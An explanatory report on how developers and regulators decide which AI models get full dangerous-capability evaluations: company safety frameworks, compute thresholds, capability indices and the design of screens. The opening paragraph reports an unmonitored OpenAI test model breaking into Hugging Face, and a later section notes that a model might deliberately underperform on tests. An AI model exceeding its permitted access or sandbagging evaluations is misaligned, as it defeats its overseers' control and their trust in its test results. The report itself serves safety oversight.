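In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model because staff had underestimated what it could do. A test that underestimates a model's capability could lead a company to skip a full safety evaluation in the same way. OpenAI now requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning on models at or above the level of its Sol model, which increases computation by about 20%.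 It is also rewriting its safety framework.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework relies on early warning evaluations. Staff set each evaluation's alert threshold low enough to flag a model before it reaches a dangerous level. After a model's first release, they reassess later versions only if these have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

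Anthropic used to have a numerical trigger for comprehensive assessments. From October 2024, it ran one after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated post-training improvements. It had lengthened the interval from three months because, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter one pushed teams to test frequently but less thoroughly. Under the May 2025 version of the policy, Anthropic could release a model without stronger safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

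The July 2026 version relies on judgment. Anthropic publishes a new risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers "significantly more capable" than every model covered by its published analyses. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It also publishes a report on all its public models every three to six months, usually analyzing similar ones together. This report should cover models that didn't trigger a separate analysis, though possibly months after their release.

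Google DeepMind has also dropped a numerical trigger. Its first framework, from 2024, set a goal of evaluating models after every sixfold increase in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress. A company that relies on judgment can account for improvements that a compute figure misses, but outsiders can't easily check whether it applies words like "significantly" consistently. These choices matter beyond the three companies because GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 others with frameworks like Anthropic's and notes that such frameworks helped shape laws in California, New York and the EU.

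### Comparing a model with one already tested

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer compare a new model with one that has already had a full risk assessment. The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it scores no higher than the earlier model on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also have no reason to expect new kinds of risk, and must know of no difference in design, tools or safeguards that would raise the risk. A model that qualifies doesn't need independent external evaluation.

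Requiring a lower or equal score on every benchmark is much stricter than comparing averages, because a specialized model can't offset a high score in biology with low scores elsewhere. Without a margin of error, though, a model exactly as capable as the reference would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing all ten of a set of benchmarks with independent random errors. With a generous margin, a series of small capability increases could go unnoticed if each new model became the reference for the next. Developers can prevent this by always comparing with the last model that had a full evaluation.

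The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes a longer sequence in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Evaluators first compare a model's benchmark scores with those of earlier models, which takes a few days. If the comparison can't establish that the model is safe, they test for skills that experts consider bottlenecks, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. This can take a couple of weeks or more. For the most worrying models, they simulate large parts of an attack, for instance by measuring how much a model helps novices complete a series of laboratory tasks.

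Developers typically skip the whole sequence for models they expect to stay well below the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum considers this early judgment sufficient evidence of lower risk, but the judgment is only as reliable as the developer's forecast, and OpenAI's forecast was wrong for the model that broke into Hugging Face. For models closer to a threshold, the Forum warns that small benchmark gains can correspond to meaningful progress toward danger. It suggests erring on the side of testing too many models, because missing a dangerous model is worse than running an extra test.

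### Anthropic's index and Claude Mythos Preview

To assess Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic built its own version of the ECI from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It used the index to check whether progress was speeding up, which could mean that AI had begun to accelerate AI research. Anthropic fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen model and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the assessment, gives the results for three choices of that model.

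| Model at the break | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The answer depends heavily on where the line breaks. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research involves AI doubling the rate of progress, so a ratio of 2 would be a natural cutoff. One of these ratios is below the cutoff, one equals it and one is more than double it. The highest ratio covers only the roughly two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Most benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score uncertain. The later Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above the older trend.

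Even a precise ratio couldn't show what had caused the acceleration. Anthropic attributed it to human research, a conclusion that needed evidence from outside the index. The index is useful for detecting changes, but Anthropic couldn't use it alone to clear the model.

Anthropic had already run into a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In February 2026, it said that the threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder to rule out, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it wouldn't have to rely on those assessments alone. It published the report for Opus 4.6 in February, although it had determined that the model didn't cross the threshold. Treating every model as flagged is the cautious response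 when a screen can no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones.

### Training compute as a legal screen

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest screen to apply because a developer can estimate it before training starts, without running a test. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model and reduce the risks. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold.

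California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for post-training. Some of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law mainly requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report on how they assess risks, so it doesn't automatically require a particular test for a model that crosses the compute threshold.

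The higher threshold already misses capable models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), that figure includes post-training. A reply there notes that the disclosure covers only most of the models, so the largest, such as Mythos Preview, may have used more. SB 53 could therefore still cover Anthropic's strongest models while missing others that advanced the frontier.

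Anthropic's Sam McCandlish also says that relying on the 10²⁶ FLOPs cutoff alone left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, a company's own estimate of capability and a compute screen both missed the same model. Anthropic supported 10²⁶ as a starting point in California but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower cutoff to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes the company trains its models more efficiently.

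A lower compute line also brings in more harmless models. The investor David Sacks objects that a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, with a line at 10²⁵, would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt startups, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports. How much a false alarm burdens a company depends on what the law requires. A small company could manage an afternoon of automated tests much more easily than two weeks of testing by outside experts. Lawmakers could therefore set a low compute line for the cheap test and use its results to decide which models need a full evaluation.

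Any fixed compute threshold will go out of date. In the small training runs by Patel and Han, better data and methods together cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of about 44 in six years. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about three and a half years, so lowering the threshold tenfold would gain only that much time. The improvement may be faster at the frontier. backslashN worries that such improvement also undermines proposed international agreements, because computing clusters too small to monitor could soon train dangerous models.

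### The case for clearing models cheaply

The main reason to screen is that there are too many models to evaluate fully. Kearns's survey alone covered 4,395 open models. At METR's pace of at least a week per model, one team would need more than 80 years to test them all. Most are small and weak, which a quick test can confirm in minutes. Without a screen, evaluators would probably choose models by developer or by how much attention a release got, and could easily overlook an obscure but capable one.

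Testing every model can also make each test worse. In the example, the screen selects 27 models, which take 54 weeks to evaluate fully. If the same team divided that time among all 100 models, each would get less than three working days. If these rushed evaluations found only 70% of dangerous capabilities, they would miss three of the ten dangerous models, while the screen followed by thorough tests would miss one. This is a realistic concern. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step.

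Developers can also repeat a cheap test throughout training and after every update, which would be impractical with a full evaluation. A sudden jump in the score can alert them early enough to tighten security or restrict internal access.

### Where a general score fails

Screening is hardest to justify for models that differ from those used to calibrate the screen, such as specialized biology models like Evo 2. The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for such models, so low training compute alone doesn't exempt them from closer examination.

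Testing a model before post-training misses whatever post-training adds, such as the large gain from GPT-4o to o3. A general score taken afterward would reflect most of a broad gain like that, but it could miss a gain in one hazardous skill.

Better tools can make a model more dangerous without further training, so a model that can't carry out an attack today may be able to with software released next month. People can also combine models that aren't dangerous alone, using one for ideas and another for technical details, and tests of one model at a time can't detect this. A model might also underperform deliberately, so an unexpectedly low score is a reason to look more closely.

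Developers usually want high scores, but a low score on a screening test lets them avoid weeks of further testing and perhaps a delayed release. They could lower the score by testing the model with poor prompts or without its best tools. Defenses against training for a test might not catch this, because they mostly detect inflated scores.

All of these failures make a low score weaker evidence that a model is safe, but a high score is still just as concerning. A general score is therefore better for adding models to the full evaluation list than for removing them.

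### Designing a defensible screen

Evaluators should validate a screen against full evaluations of the hazardous skill itself, because agreement with a general index doesn't show how many dangerous models the screen would miss. No one yet has enough dangerous models to do this. If a screen flags 9 of 10 dangerous models, its true sensitivity (the share of all dangerous models it would flag) could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. The screen would have to flag about 60 dangerous models without a miss for evaluators to be reasonably confident that its sensitivity exceeds 95%. Until enough dangerous models are available, evaluators can use graded scores on hazard tests, which provide information from weaker models too.

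Adding a short hazard-specific test to the general one should help more than lowering the general test's cutoff. Suppose each test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and evaluators examine any model that either test flags. If the tests' errors were independent, the combined sensitivity would be 99%, with about 42 full evaluations. Reaching the same sensitivity by lowering one test's cutoff would take about 62. The actual gain would be smaller because real errors overlap. For example, poor prompting could lower a model's scores on both tests.

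The results also have to hold within model families and for developers left out of the calibration. In the example, six of the ten dangerous models might come from one developer. If the screen flags all six and three of the other four, its overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity for the other developers' models is only 75%, an estimate based on just four models.

The cutoff should depend on the risk of a model just below it, rather than on the average risk of all cleared models. It also needs a margin for noise, because a model whose true score is exactly at the level of concern will score below that level about half the time. To reduce the chance of clearing such a model to 5%, evaluators would have to set the cutoff about 17 percentage points below the level of concern on a 20-question test, or about 5 points below it on a 200-question test. Some changes, such as specialized training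 data, major new post-training and access to powerful new tools, should lead to hazard tests whatever the score.

Random audits of cleared models show whether the screen still works. In the example, fully evaluating 7 of the 73 cleared models would add about a quarter to the workload and have only a 10% chance of finding the one dangerous model. But if the screen had deteriorated and 10 of the 73 were dangerous, the same audit would have a 66% chance of finding at least one. Auditors should choose the models themselves so developers can't predict which ones will get a full evaluation.

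Finally, every clearance needs an expiry date. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time, because users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities after its release. Six months, the longest gap between Anthropic's regular risk reports, would be a reasonable maximum, with an earlier retest after any major change to the model or its tools. An expiry date offers much less protection for open-weight models, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Evaluators of these models therefore have to allow in advance for abilities that other people could add through further training and better tools.
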